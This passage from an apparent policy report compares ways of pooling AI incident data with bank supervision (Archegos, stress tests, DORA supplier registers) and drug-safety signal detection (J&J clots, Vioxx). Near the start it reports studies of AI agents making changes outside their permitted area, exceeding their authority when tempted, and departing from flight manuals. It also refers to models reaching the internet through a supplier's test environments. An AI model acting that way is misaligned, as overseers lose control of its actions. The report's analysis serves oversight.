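Whether this similarity is excessive, and by how much, depends on how similar one expects independent models to be. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the conclusion can change drastically with the baseline and with the choice of models and questions. For example, if one wrong option is especially tempting, many models will choose it even if they have nothing special in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. They then measured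 the structural similarity of 38 models' responses to unrelated prompts by testing how well a compression program could shrink them together. On all ten benchmarks, pairs with less similar responses shared fewer wrong answers. The correlation between dissimilarity and shared errors was modest, averaging −0.22, but it held after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning.

Two other studies looked at numerical answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on different questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models to estimate quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors. N answers whose errors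 have an average correlation of r are as informative as N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent answers. At a correlation of 0.59, 30 answers are as informative as 1.65 independent ones, and adding more answers would never raise that to 1.7.

The evidence closest to real work comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026). The study repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program and made overlapping mistakes. In the new study, AI agents wrote the programs, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. The 48 programs that passed a screening test then ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the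 same inputs.

The errors mostly came from a few difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. For instance, many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. The task itself therefore explained much of what the failures had in common, as it did for the human programmers. Diversity still helped, since letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Neither people nor models fail fully independently, but backups can be worth having even when their failures are correlated.

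### From benchmark errors to safety incidents

These studies make it plausible that a situation that causes one developer's model to fail will also cause others to fail, but they do not show how often these shared failures lead to incidents. Benchmarks test every model on the same questions, whereas deployed models are given different tasks and have different tools and safeguards. Two models with the same weakness will both have incidents only if each encounters a situation that exposes it and nothing else prevents the incidents.

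Agents can fail far more often when a task contains a particular hazard. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested agents running on 16 models on the same kinds of task with and without particular hazards. On average, the agents made changes outside their permitted area in 0.5% of runs without a hazard and 24.5% of runs with a matching one. They exceeded their authority in none of the ordinary runs and in 43% of runs with a temptation to do so. An ordinary benchmark, without these hazards, would have missed nearly all of these failures. The averages don't show whether the models failed on the same tasks, but they suggest that if a supplier introduced a hazard at several developers at once, it could cause a cluster of incidents in models that had all looked safe.

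*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) comes nearer to testing for shared misconduct. It put agents in charge of simulated aircraft emergencies and examined the failures of four models in detail. At least three of the four sometimes gave the same type of reason for departing from the flight manual, and these cases were concentrated in four scenario templates. Across all twelve models tested, the success rate on tasks from those templates rose by 0.38 points for each point of overall success, compared with 1.23 on the other tasks. Because better models improved much less on these tasks, developers should not count on general progress to remove the failures that their models share.

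Benchmark results do not, however, measure common causes outside the models. Four models could all have reached the internet through Irregular's tests even if they had no errors in common, and a sealed network would have kept even nearly identical models safe. The two kinds of correlation also produce different patterns of failure. A supplier's fault tends to cause varied failures among its customers after a particular date, like the invented tickets about a mistyped setting, a missing log and a stolen password. A weakness that models share causes similar failures at any time, wherever the right situation arises.

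## How bank supervisors find exposures that firms share

An analyst usually can't find a common cause until something fails. A shared exposure exists before any failure, so anyone who knows what each firm owns and whom it depends on can look for it. Bank supervisors have done this systematically since the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when banks in many countries turned out to have made similar bets on US mortgages. They have far stronger powers over banks than anyone has over AI developers, but they have still missed large risks.

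### Why five careful banks can be unsafe together

Suppose five banks own bonds issued by the same company. Buyers normally absorb $20 million of these bonds a day before the price starts to drop. Each bank therefore limits its holding to $200 million, the amount it could sell in ten days.

| Bank | Holding ($ million) | Limit ($ million) | Days needed to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 200 | 9 |
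| B | 150 | 200 | 7.5 |
| C | 190 | 200 | 9.5 |
| D | 120 | 200 | 6 |
| E | 160 | 200 | 8 |
| All five | 800 | None | 40 |

An examiner who checked the banks one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each is within its limit. But each bank's calculation assumes that nobody else is selling. Bad news about the company would give all five a reason to sell on the same day, and together they would need 40 days to sell at a normal price. The price would collapse, and the slowest banks to sell would lose the most.

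A supervisor with all five portfolios only has to add up the holdings. The sum is useful only if the banks identify the bond the same way and the supervisor can see all the large holders. If C and E are foreign banks that report elsewhere, the total appears to be $450 million, or 22.5 days of selling.

AI developers could face a similar problem. Several might depend on the same supplier of test environments, and each might feel safe because it could move to a rival supplier within a month. But if the rival can take on only one new client a month, only the first developer to leave could move in that time.

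### What Archegos's banks could see

Archegos Capital Management invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Its collapse in March 2021 cost its banks more than $10 billion. *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study by the EU's securities markets authority (ESMA), reconstructs how this happened.

Archegos bet heavily on a few companies' shares, mostly through total return swaps, in which the bank pays the client if the share price rises and the client pays the bank if it falls. The bank typically buys the shares itself, so that its gains on them cover what it owes the client. The client deposits only a fraction of the bet, known as the initial margin. With a 20% margin, a $100 million deposit supports a $500 million bet, and a 20% fall in the share price uses up the deposit. At Credit Suisse, the average margin on Archegos's swaps fell from 20% to 7.5% in 2019. At 7.5%,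 the same deposit supports a $1.33 billion bet, and a 7.5% fall uses it up.

Each of Archegos's prime brokers, the banks that financed its trades, knew the size of its own swaps with Archegos, the deposit it held and the shares it had bought, but not how many similar swaps Archegos had with other banks. Archegos did not have to publish its positions, because the US rule on disclosing stakes above 5% did not count swaps. It also did not have to file the confidential reports required of hedge funds, because it was a family office, a firm that manages one family's wealth. A bank could ask Archegos about its other positions, but the answer might be false. In 2024 a jury convicted Archegos's founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud in a case that included lies to the banks.

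Public filings contained a clue, because the banks had to disclose the shares they had bought. ESMA cites an estimate, made after the collapse, that at the end of 2020 banks held more than 20% of the equity of three companies linked to Archegos and more than 40% of a fourth. But the filings did not show that one client was behind these holdings.

On March 22, 2021, one of the stocks fell by almost 7% and kept falling. Archegos could not pay what it owed on the swaps and defaulted on March 26. The banks then sold the shares they had bought, and two of the stocks fell by more than 27% that day. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley and UBS $0.9 billion each, and Mitsubishi UFJ $0.3 billion. As in the invented example, slower sellers tended to lose more.

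Credit Suisse lost money on Archegos partly because it ignored risks it could see, as well as because it didn't know the other banks' positions. The bank hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*, Paul, Weiss concluded that the bank's own systems had identified the risks and that the responsible unit had "systematically ignored" them. The bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos in the days before the collapse. Credit Suisse might well have ignored information about the other banks' positions too, which is a reason to give pooled data to somebody who can overrule a firm, as well as to the firms themselves.

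### The warning signs in Europe's data

EU banks already had to report their swaps with Archegos under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), which covers all derivatives. When the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) later searched these reports, it found trades with eight EU counterparties in six banking groups. Archegos's exposure had grown by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March 2021, and five stocks made up 80% of its bets on rising prices. Its position in one stock had grown 35-fold since August. A week before the default, that position was almost twice the stock's normal daily trading volume. ESMA concludes that there were warning signs two months before the collapse, even though it could see only part of Archegos's business.

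This shows that the data were good enough to reveal the risk to someone who knew which client to look for. ESMA's analysts knew that in 2022, but in February 2021 they would have had to pick the client out from everyone else who traded derivatives. They could have screened for clients with large, fast-growing positions in a few stocks at several banks, but the study does not test how many harmless clients such a screen would have flagged.

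Missing contributors also made the data misleading. Most of the trades that ESMA could see in 2020 were with UK banks, which stopped reporting to the EU system at the end of that year. Archegos's recorded exposure therefore dropped in early 2021, just before its real exposure surged. An AI pool with six contributors would be even more vulnerable, because one developer's departure could remove a large share of the records.

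Banks could not have used the data to protect themselves. *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* notes that the reports went only to supervisors, and that risk officers at financial firms doubted the reports would prevent another such collapse. A supervisor could have acted without revealing one bank's business to another, for example by telling every bank to demand larger deposits for concentrated positions. But the supervisor would first have had to find the pattern, and then be willing to upset the banks' clients.

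Reporting rules changed less after Archegos than one might expect:

- Since November 2021, US firms have had to report swaps on single shares to a data repository. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had adopted the underlying rules years before Archegos failed.
- In 2023, the SEC required large hedge fund advisers to report extraordinary losses and serious margin problems within 72 hours. Family offices remained exempt, so Archegos would not have had to file.
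- The SEC proposed in December 2021 that traders with very large swap positions should disclose them publicly. It dropped the proposal in 2025.

US regulators can now see swaps they could not see in 2021, but they still do not get regular reports on a family office's whole portfolio.

### How supervisors combine banks' records

Bank supervisors start by requiring banks to submit data in a standard form. The Federal Reserve's main collection, the FR Y-14, applies to banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets. These groups send monthly files on individual mortgages and credit card accounts, and quarterly files on securities, trading positions and corporate loans of $1 million or more. Each corporate loan record identifies the borrower and includes the bank's own risk rating, so an analyst can total what the large banks have lent to one company and see whether one bank rates it as much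 safer than the others do.

Banks hand over this detail partly because they must and partly because the law protects its confidentiality. The Federal Reserve treats each bank's FR Y-14 data as confidential. US law also protects "confidential supervisory information", which includes examination reports, supervisory ratings and much of the correspondence between a bank and its examiners. A bank may not publish this information without permission, and supervisors can resist demands for it in lawsuits, although a court can sometimes overrule them. A bank that gives its supervisor a legally privileged document keeps that privilege against everyone else.

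Similar protection might ease the fear of litigation that McGregor blames for companies' silence about AI incidents. It would not remove that fear, because plaintiffs can still demand a bank's ordinary business records even when the bank has sent the same facts to a supervisor. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a supervisor is doing its job.

Examiners then compare banks by asking several of them the same questions at once, which the Federal Reserve calls a horizontal review. This can reveal an outlier, such as a bank that demands much smaller deposits from hedge funds than its peers do. It can also reveal that all the banks rely on the same optimistic assumption, but examiners need a standard that does not come from the banks to recognize this, because the assumption would look normal if they compared the banks only with each other.

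National data are not enough for supervising banks that operate worldwide. When Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, failed in 2008, authorities struggled to work out who was exposed to it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, responded by developing a common data template for the largest global banks. Since 2013, a hub at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel has combined the data and sent reports to participating supervisors. The data first covered each bank's largest exposures to other institutions, and later included its main sources of funding and more detail about its balance sheet. This should help a supervisor notice that several foreign banks depend on the same institution. But lists of each bank's largest exposures can miss a client to which every bank has a moderate exposure, even if the total is large.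 Adding up complete portfolios would avoid this, and researchers have proposed doing so on encrypted data so that nobody sees an individual bank's positions.

### Giving every bank the same bad year

Totals show that banks share an exposure but not how much they could lose from it. Supervisors estimate this with a stress test, which applies the same hypothetical crisis to every bank. In the Federal Reserve's 2024 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and commercial property prices fell 40%. The Federal Reserve ran its own models on the banks' FR Y-14 data to estimate each bank's losses and remaining capital. It projected that the 31 banks tested would lose about $685 billion in total and that all 31 would stay above the minimum capital requirements.

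Supervisors can compare very different portfolios by estimating how much each would lose in the same scenario. The results can also lead to action. In the first such US test, in 2009, supervisors found that ten of the 19 largest banking groups needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital.

The method has two weaknesses that matter for shared exposures. First, it mostly treats each bank separately, so it does not fully capture how one bank's sales lower the value of what the others own. Second, the largest trading banks must assume that their own biggest counterparty defaults, and this may be a different firm for each bank. A client that ranks third at every bank could escape this part of the test even if its failure would do the most damage overall. In 2024, the Federal Reserve separately explored the failure of five large hedge funds, which comes closer to the Archegos problem.

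AI developers could likewise all answer the same question: "If your supplier's test environments had been connected to the internet for the past month, which of your agents could have reached it, and how would you have known?" The answers would show which developers rely on the supplier to isolate tests from the internet and which have their own checks. Regular exercises like this might have prompted Anthropic's search before July 2026.

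A scenario tests only the risks its designers think of. Supervisors can also have the data and do too little, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a clear recent example. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of bonds that many US banks had bought when rates were low. On March 6, the head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, warned in a speech that banks had ended 2022 with about $620 billion of losses on bonds they had not yet sold. Silicon Valley Bank failed four days later, after customers had withdrawn $42 billion in a single day.

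Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had already identified many of its problems. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times its peers' average. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerability or done enough to make it fix the weaknesses they found. Stress tests did not help either, because the bank was not due to take one until 2024, and the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed low or falling interest rates, as in a typical recession. The supervisors needed to imagine the right crisis and act faster on what they knew, and more data would have made little difference.

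### Finding the suppliers that everyone uses

Banks can also share a technology supplier, which is closer to the problem AI developers had with Irregular. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. Each entry records the supplier, which of the firm's activities depend on it, and how hard it would be to replace. Firms also have to record important subcontractors, so the registers can show that two banks with different software suppliers ultimately depend on the same data centre.

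ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities use the registers to identify critical suppliers:

1. They collect the registers from financial firms across the EU.
2. Together with national supervisors, they assess how much damage a supplier's failure would do. They consider how many firms use it and how important those firms are, whether it supports critical activities, and whether customers could switch to someone else.
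3. They notify the suppliers that appear critical, consider any objections and make a final decision.

In November 2025, the authorities designated 19 suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) says these include cloud companies, data centres, network providers and firms that make technology specifically for finance. Each now has a lead overseer that can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations, with financial penalties in some circumstances. However, the overseer may have no authority over much of a supplier's business. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list names some suppliers' EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud companies could still be limited.

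The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference on December 2, 2026 said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, and that DORA's joint oversight director said AI companies had expressed interest in joining. There is no timetable for adding them. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that the European Central Bank advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to prepare fallbacks with other providers.

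Designation would address a different problem from the one in this summer's tests, because DORA exists to protect banks from their suppliers. Supervisors could use it to learn that hundreds of banks depend on Anthropic, but not that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all depended on Irregular. To find that shared dependence, an authority would need registers from the developers, covering the firms that test and host their models and supply their data and software. With only a handful of developers, comparing the registers would take an afternoon.

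Such a register would have shown that Irregular, a small start-up, had become a shared exposure for four leading developers, which is a good reason to inspect how it isolates its tests. It would not have revealed that those tests were open to the internet.

### A first look at pooled incidents

DORA also requires financial firms to report major technology incidents, meaning those with a high adverse impact on systems that support important activities. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 of them in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. About a third affected more than one country, and only 10% were related to cybersecurity. Outside suppliers caused a third of the failures, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026).

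These figures support the case for looking at suppliers, but they do not show how many separate faults there were. If one supplier's outage disrupts 40 banks and each files a report, the total may rise by 40. The European Commission's template helps because firms use the first notification to state whether the incident came from a supplier or another financial firm, but an analyst still has to match reports of the same fault. The rate per firm is also a poor measure, since it gives a small broker the same weight as a bank with millions of customers. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that reporting practices remain inconsistent across the EU, so a country with few reports may simply have a higher threshold for filing them.

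### A shared format for incident reports

The inconsistency is worse between continents, where a bank may have to describe one outage to several authorities on different forms. FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) offers them a common set of 87 items, of which 39 are optional. They fall into four groups:

| Group | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting details | Who is reporting, and to whom? | Firm's identifier, authorities receiving the report, contact person |
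| Incident details | What happened? | Type of incident, how the firm discovered it, dates and times |
| Impact assessment | What harm did it do? | Severity, services disrupted, customers affected, countries |
| Incident closure | Why did it happen, and what will the firm do? | Cause, lessons, remedial action |

*Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), a summary from the Financial Stability Institute, describes a format that lets a firm send an initial report before it knows the cause of an incident, then an intermediate and a final one. In the final report, the firm should state whether the incident originated inside the firm, at a supplier or elsewhere. The format also records which authorities already have the report and lets one authority forward it to another. Computers can check and compare the entries using a machine-readable version.

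FIRE is only a reporting format. The FSB does not collect any reports, and the format does not specify which incidents firms must report or how soon. Each authority decides whether to adopt all, part or none of it. The FCA, a UK financial regulator, has already aligned its descriptions of open, resolved and closed incidents with FIRE's. The FSB plans to review experience with the format in 2027, so it is too early to say whether it has helped anyone find a common cause.

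When the FSB (2025) announced FIRE, it suggested that firms outside finance could use it too. An AI custodian could borrow its structure but would need extra fields for models and agents. It would also need a broader definition of an incident, because FIRE defines an operational incident as an event with an adverse impact on the firm, which would exclude most near misses and probably all three of the invented tickets. The first version of FIRE also covers only reports that a firm initiates. The FSB identified but did not build another type, in which an authority asks many firms about an incident that may affect the whole sector. A custodian would need this type to get reports from other developers after one finds a fault.

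### Which of these powers exist for AI developers

The EU has come closest to giving a public authority a bank supervisor's powers over AI developers. In August 2026, the European Commission made its first demand for information under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Companies must answer, and the Commission can fine those that ignore a repeated request. It can also evaluate models itself, ask companies to take specific measures, and fine them up to 3% of annual turnover for breaking the rules.

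These are substantial powers, but the Commission has so far used them to question only selected companies. It did not send the security questions to some developers because it was already in close contact with them. That may be efficient for checking compliance, but it makes the answers harder to compare.

| Tool | For banks | For AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular data in a standard form | FR Y-14 in the US; the template for the largest global banks | No common dataset, though the Commission can demand information from individual developers |
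| Registers of suppliers | Required by DORA | No equivalent duty |
| Oversight of critical suppliers | 19 suppliers designated under DORA | Covers some cloud companies, but for the sake of their financial customers |
| A common scenario | Regular stress tests | The Commission can evaluate models, but there is no common compulsory scenario |

A register of suppliers would probably be the easiest of these tools to copy. It needs no transcripts or user data, and a developer can complete it without admitting that anything has gone wrong. It reveals commercial relationships, but supervisors already receive that kind of information from thousands of financial firms. Regularly reported data on incidents and tests would reveal far more and cost more to collect and protect.

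## How drug regulators detect a signal in pooled reports

Drug regulators mostly start with reports of harm and look for a product that might explain them, whereas bank supervisors can look for shared exposures before anything goes wrong.

Countries began to pool these reports after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before doctors recognised the connection in 1961. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* describes the World Health Organization's monitoring programme, founded in 1968, as a response to that disaster. The programme's database, VigiBase, held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026, according to *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026). About four-fifths of the reports concern medicines and the rest vaccines (*VigiBase*, 2026).

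Regulators need the reports because clinical trials miss rare harms. A reaction that affects one patient in 100,000 has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a trial that gives the drug to 5,000 people. Barrett and colleagues add that trials often exclude vulnerable patients and may end before slow reactions develop. Even after approval, a rare reaction may appear only once or twice in a small country.

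### Comparing reports with other reports

Regulators often know how many reports they have received about a drug but not how many people took it, so they can't calculate the risk per patient. Disproportionality analysis avoids this problem by comparing the drug's reports with those for all other drugs. If an event makes up a much larger share of the drug's reports than of the others, the drug deserves a closer look.

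Here is an invented database of 10,000 reports:

| | Reports of the event | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 9,700 | 9,800 |
| Total | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |

Analysts commonly use three measures. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* describes the first two, and *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors* describes the third.

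- The proportional reporting ratio divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of the other reports: [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]. The event makes up 10% of the drug's reports and 1.02% of the others, so the ratio is 9.8.
- The reporting odds ratio is (a × d) / (b × c), which compares the odds that a report on the drug concerns the event with the same odds for other drugs. Here it is 10.8. The two ratios are close whenever the event is a small share of reports.
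- The information component is log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]. The expected number is what the drug would have if the event were equally common in all drugs' reports, or 200 × 120 / 10,000 = 2.4. That gives log₂(20.5 / 2.9), or about 2.8. A value of 0 means that the drug has as many reports of the event as expected, and each additional point means a doubling.

The information component is a Bayesian measure, and the added 0.5 helps keep a small number of reports from producing an extreme value. Suppose a drug has one report of an event when the expected number is 0.01. The raw ratio is 100, but adding 0.5 to both numbers reduces it to about 3.

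Analysts also need a rule for when to investigate. A common rule for the proportional reporting ratio requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports of the event with the drug, a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 (which chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time) and a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1. For the information component, the lower end of the 95% range must be above 0. The example easily meets both rules, with a confidence interval of 6.2 to 15.5 for the ratio and a lower end of 2.1 for the information component.

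These thresholds are conventions. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders*, for instance, requires a ratio of 3 instead of 2. A large database contains so many drug-event pairs that some will pass by chance, so *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* corrects for the number of pairs tested.

### The same reports in ten separate databases

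Now suppose that ten national authorities each hold a tenth of the reports and do not share them. Each has two reports of the event with the drug, 18 other reports on the drug, ten reports of the event with other drugs and 970 other reports. Every authority calculates the same ratio as before, 9.8, because all four counts are a tenth of their pooled values. But none has the minimum of three reports, and the lower bound of the information component falls from 2.1 to −0.8. All ten authorities would therefore dismiss a pattern that is clear in the pooled reports.

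An exactly even split exaggerates the benefit of pooling. If each of the 20 reports went to a random authority, the probability that none would receive three or more is about one in 42,000, and on average about three of the ten authorities would reach the minimum. Pooling would still provide much stronger evidence, but at least one authority would probably have noticed something without it.

Pooling helps more when events are rarer. With six reports instead of 20, and the same ratio, the chance that any authority receives three is only about 16%. In the pooled data, the information component still has a lower bound of about 1, which is a clear signal.

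### Six clots among millions of doses

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which pools US vaccine reports, helped regulators detect a signal quickly from a handful of reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use on February 27, 2021. Forty-five days later, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use. According to *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021), the agencies had received six reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low level of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form.

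The clotting cases were a tiny part of the pooled reports. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee et al., 2021) covers 13,725 reports on the vaccine, 97% of them non-serious. By late April, reviewers had identified 17 cases of clots with low platelets, including three with no clots in the brain.

Six reports were enough because the combination is so rare. *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*, a study of Finland's whole population, found that the brain-clot form normally occurs in 0.18 people per million in any four weeks. At that rate, about 1.4 cases would be expected over four weeks among the nearly 8 million people vaccinated by April 21, and fewer in practice, because many of them had been vaccinated less than four weeks earlier. There were 12 cases by that date. The comparison is rough because Americans who chose this vaccine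 may differ from Finns, but that would hardly explain such a large gap.

Other kinds of monitoring covered too few people to find this, whereas VAERS could receive a report on anyone in the country. In the vaccine's clinical trial, 21,895 people had received it. At the rate the CDC later calculated, 3.83 cases per million doses, a trial of that size had about an 8% chance of including at least one case. It did include one, but doctors could not tell from a single case whether the vaccine was responsible. The CDC also sent health surveys by text message to about 339,000 recipients, but at the same rate, only about one case would be expected among them.

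The agencies also knew the number of doses given, which drug regulators often don't know, so they could calculate rates for different groups. The rate was 11.8 cases per million doses among women in their thirties and 0.9 among women 50 or older, with no reported cases in men. On April 23, the CDC's advisers voted 10–4 to resume vaccination with a warning. They had an estimate that resuming would prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths over six months, against 26 expected cases of the clotting disorder. The pause also gave the agencies time to warn doctors not to treat these patients with heparin, a standard drug for clots, because it might make their condition worse.

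The first figures were too low, however. The 15 cases that MacNeil and colleagues counted by April 21 amount to 1.9 per million doses, about half the rate that the CDC calculated from reports through August. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take another. By then it had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths, according to *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization* (Farizo, Nair and Marks, 2022).

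This success probably depended more on doctors recognising an unusual illness than on any ratio. They also had a hint, because European doctors had already described similar clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine.

### Why the pool was late on Vioxx

Pools of reports are much worse at finding an increase in a common illness. Merck sold the arthritis painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) from 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because a trial found that long-term use increased heart attacks and strokes. More than 80 million people had taken it. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) says the drug may have caused 1.3 million additional cardiovascular events. That estimate is probably too high, because it applies the excess risk found in a long trial to everyone who took the drug,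 including people who took it briefly.

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*, worked out when VigiBase reports would have revealed the problem. They used another Bayesian measure and counted a signal when its lower bound reached 2. The first heart attack report they counted arrived in late 2003, more than four years after approval. The measure did not cross the threshold until the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug.

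The delay may be partly an artefact of the search terms. Patadia and colleagues counted reports under "acute myocardial infarction", "silent myocardial infarction" and a term for signs of restricted blood flow on a heart tracing. They did not include plain "myocardial infarction", so the database may have held earlier reports under that name.

Still, there is good reason to expect such a pool to detect a signal late. Many people who take arthritis drugs are old, and heart attacks are common at that age, so a doctor whose 74-year-old patient has one is unlikely to suspect the painkiller. But a doctor will look for an explanation when a 35-year-old woman has clots in her brain and very few platelets.

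Health records avoid this problem because they include the heart attack whether or not anybody suspects the drug. Patadia and colleagues also searched the records of about 30 million Europeans and found a signal by the third quarter of 2000, when patients on Vioxx had heart attacks at 4.5 times the rate of those not taking it. They estimate that delays in getting the data might have pushed detection back by six months to a year. They warn that their method did not correct for other differences between the patients.

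Moslemzadeh and colleagues dealt with some of those differences using British records. They compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier months, so that lasting traits such as sex or family history of heart disease could not distort the result. This method detected the risk with two years of data, while a more conventional comparison with similar patients needed three. Over the whole period, the first method estimated an 83% increase in risk and the second only 18%, so the records were more useful for detecting the risk than for estimating its size.

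In both studies, the researchers knew in hindsight which drug and which illness to examine, much as ESMA knew which client to look for when it searched the data on Archegos. The FDA created its Sentinel network in 2008 to search health data for risks that nobody has identified yet.

Earlier detection might not have led to earlier action. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of a trial in which 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller. Many people thought the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart risks in February 2001 but required only precautions on the label. A signal in VigiBase that year would have been weaker evidence than the trial.

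### Missing reports and repeated ones

Most suspected reactions never reach a pool. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared reports with more intensive monitoring. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported. Among studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%. At the 94% rate, the 20 reports in the invented table would represent more than 300 patients.

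Under-reporting does not distort the ratio if it affects every drug and event equally, because all four numbers in the table shrink by the same proportion. But reporting rates vary widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction reached the national programme. At one Australian centre, the figure for severe skin reactions was 72%. If doctors report a reaction more readily when they already suspect a particular drug, that drug will look worse than equally harmful ones.

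Pools also receive the same case more than once. A hospital and a patient may both report it, or several companies may find it in the same journal article and each file a report. Pooling makes this worse because two national databases may hold copies of the same report. Duplicates distort small counts the most. In the split example, a single duplicate would raise an authority's count from two reports to three and create a false signal.

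VigiBase's 44 million reports form nearly a thousand trillion possible pairs, so its software looks for duplicates only among reports that share a drug and a broad type of reaction. It scores each pair on details such as age, sex and dates. A match on a rare detail counts for more, since two reports that both mention an obscure drug are more likely to describe the same patient than two that both mention paracetamol. Similar reports can still describe different patients, especially in a vaccination campaign, when many people of the same age receive the same product on the same day.

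Barrett and colleagues tested a new version of this software:

| | Share of flagged pairs that were duplicates | Share of known duplicates found |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 41% | 24–53% |
| New method, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
| New method, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

Nearly half of the drug pairs flagged by the new method were false alarms, even after decades of experience with a standard report format. Privacy is part of the difficulty. The earlier method could match patients' initials, but VigiBase no longer has them. An AI pool would face the same trade-off, because removing a developer's name and the exact time of an incident would make it harder to tell whether two records describe the same event. Each of the Irregular break-ins could have produced three reports, from the developer, the tester and the company whose systems the model entered.

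### Publicity and masking

News about a drug prompts people to report old cases, an effect analysts call stimulated reporting. This can make a harmless drug look dangerous. Suppose a drug has 200 reports, two of them about the event, and its ratio against the other drugs in the table is about 1. If a newspaper story prompts eight more people to report old cases of the event, the ratio rises to 4.7 and passes every test for a signal.

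Vioxx shows how large the effect can be. Patadia and colleagues found 2,422 reports of heart attacks in VigiBase, 93% of which described attacks that happened before the drug's withdrawal but were reported only afterwards. The lower bound of the signal measure rose from 2.9 in late 2004 to 48 in 2006, when nobody was taking the drug. The risk was real, but the signal became this large because the risk had been discovered. Patadia and colleagues suggest that doctors may have felt more confident about reporting once regulators had acted, and that lawyers may have encouraged patients to come forward.

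A large number of reports about one drug can also hide the same problem in another, an effect called masking. Suppose a notorious drug adds 900 reports of the event to the comparison group in the invented table. The event's share of other drugs' reports rises from 1% to 9.3%, so the first drug's ratio falls from 9.8 to 1.07 and its signal disappears, even though its own reports haven't changed. An analyst can restore the signal by leaving the notorious drug out of the comparison. Reports of heart attacks on Vioxx could have hidden a similar risk from another painkiller in this way.

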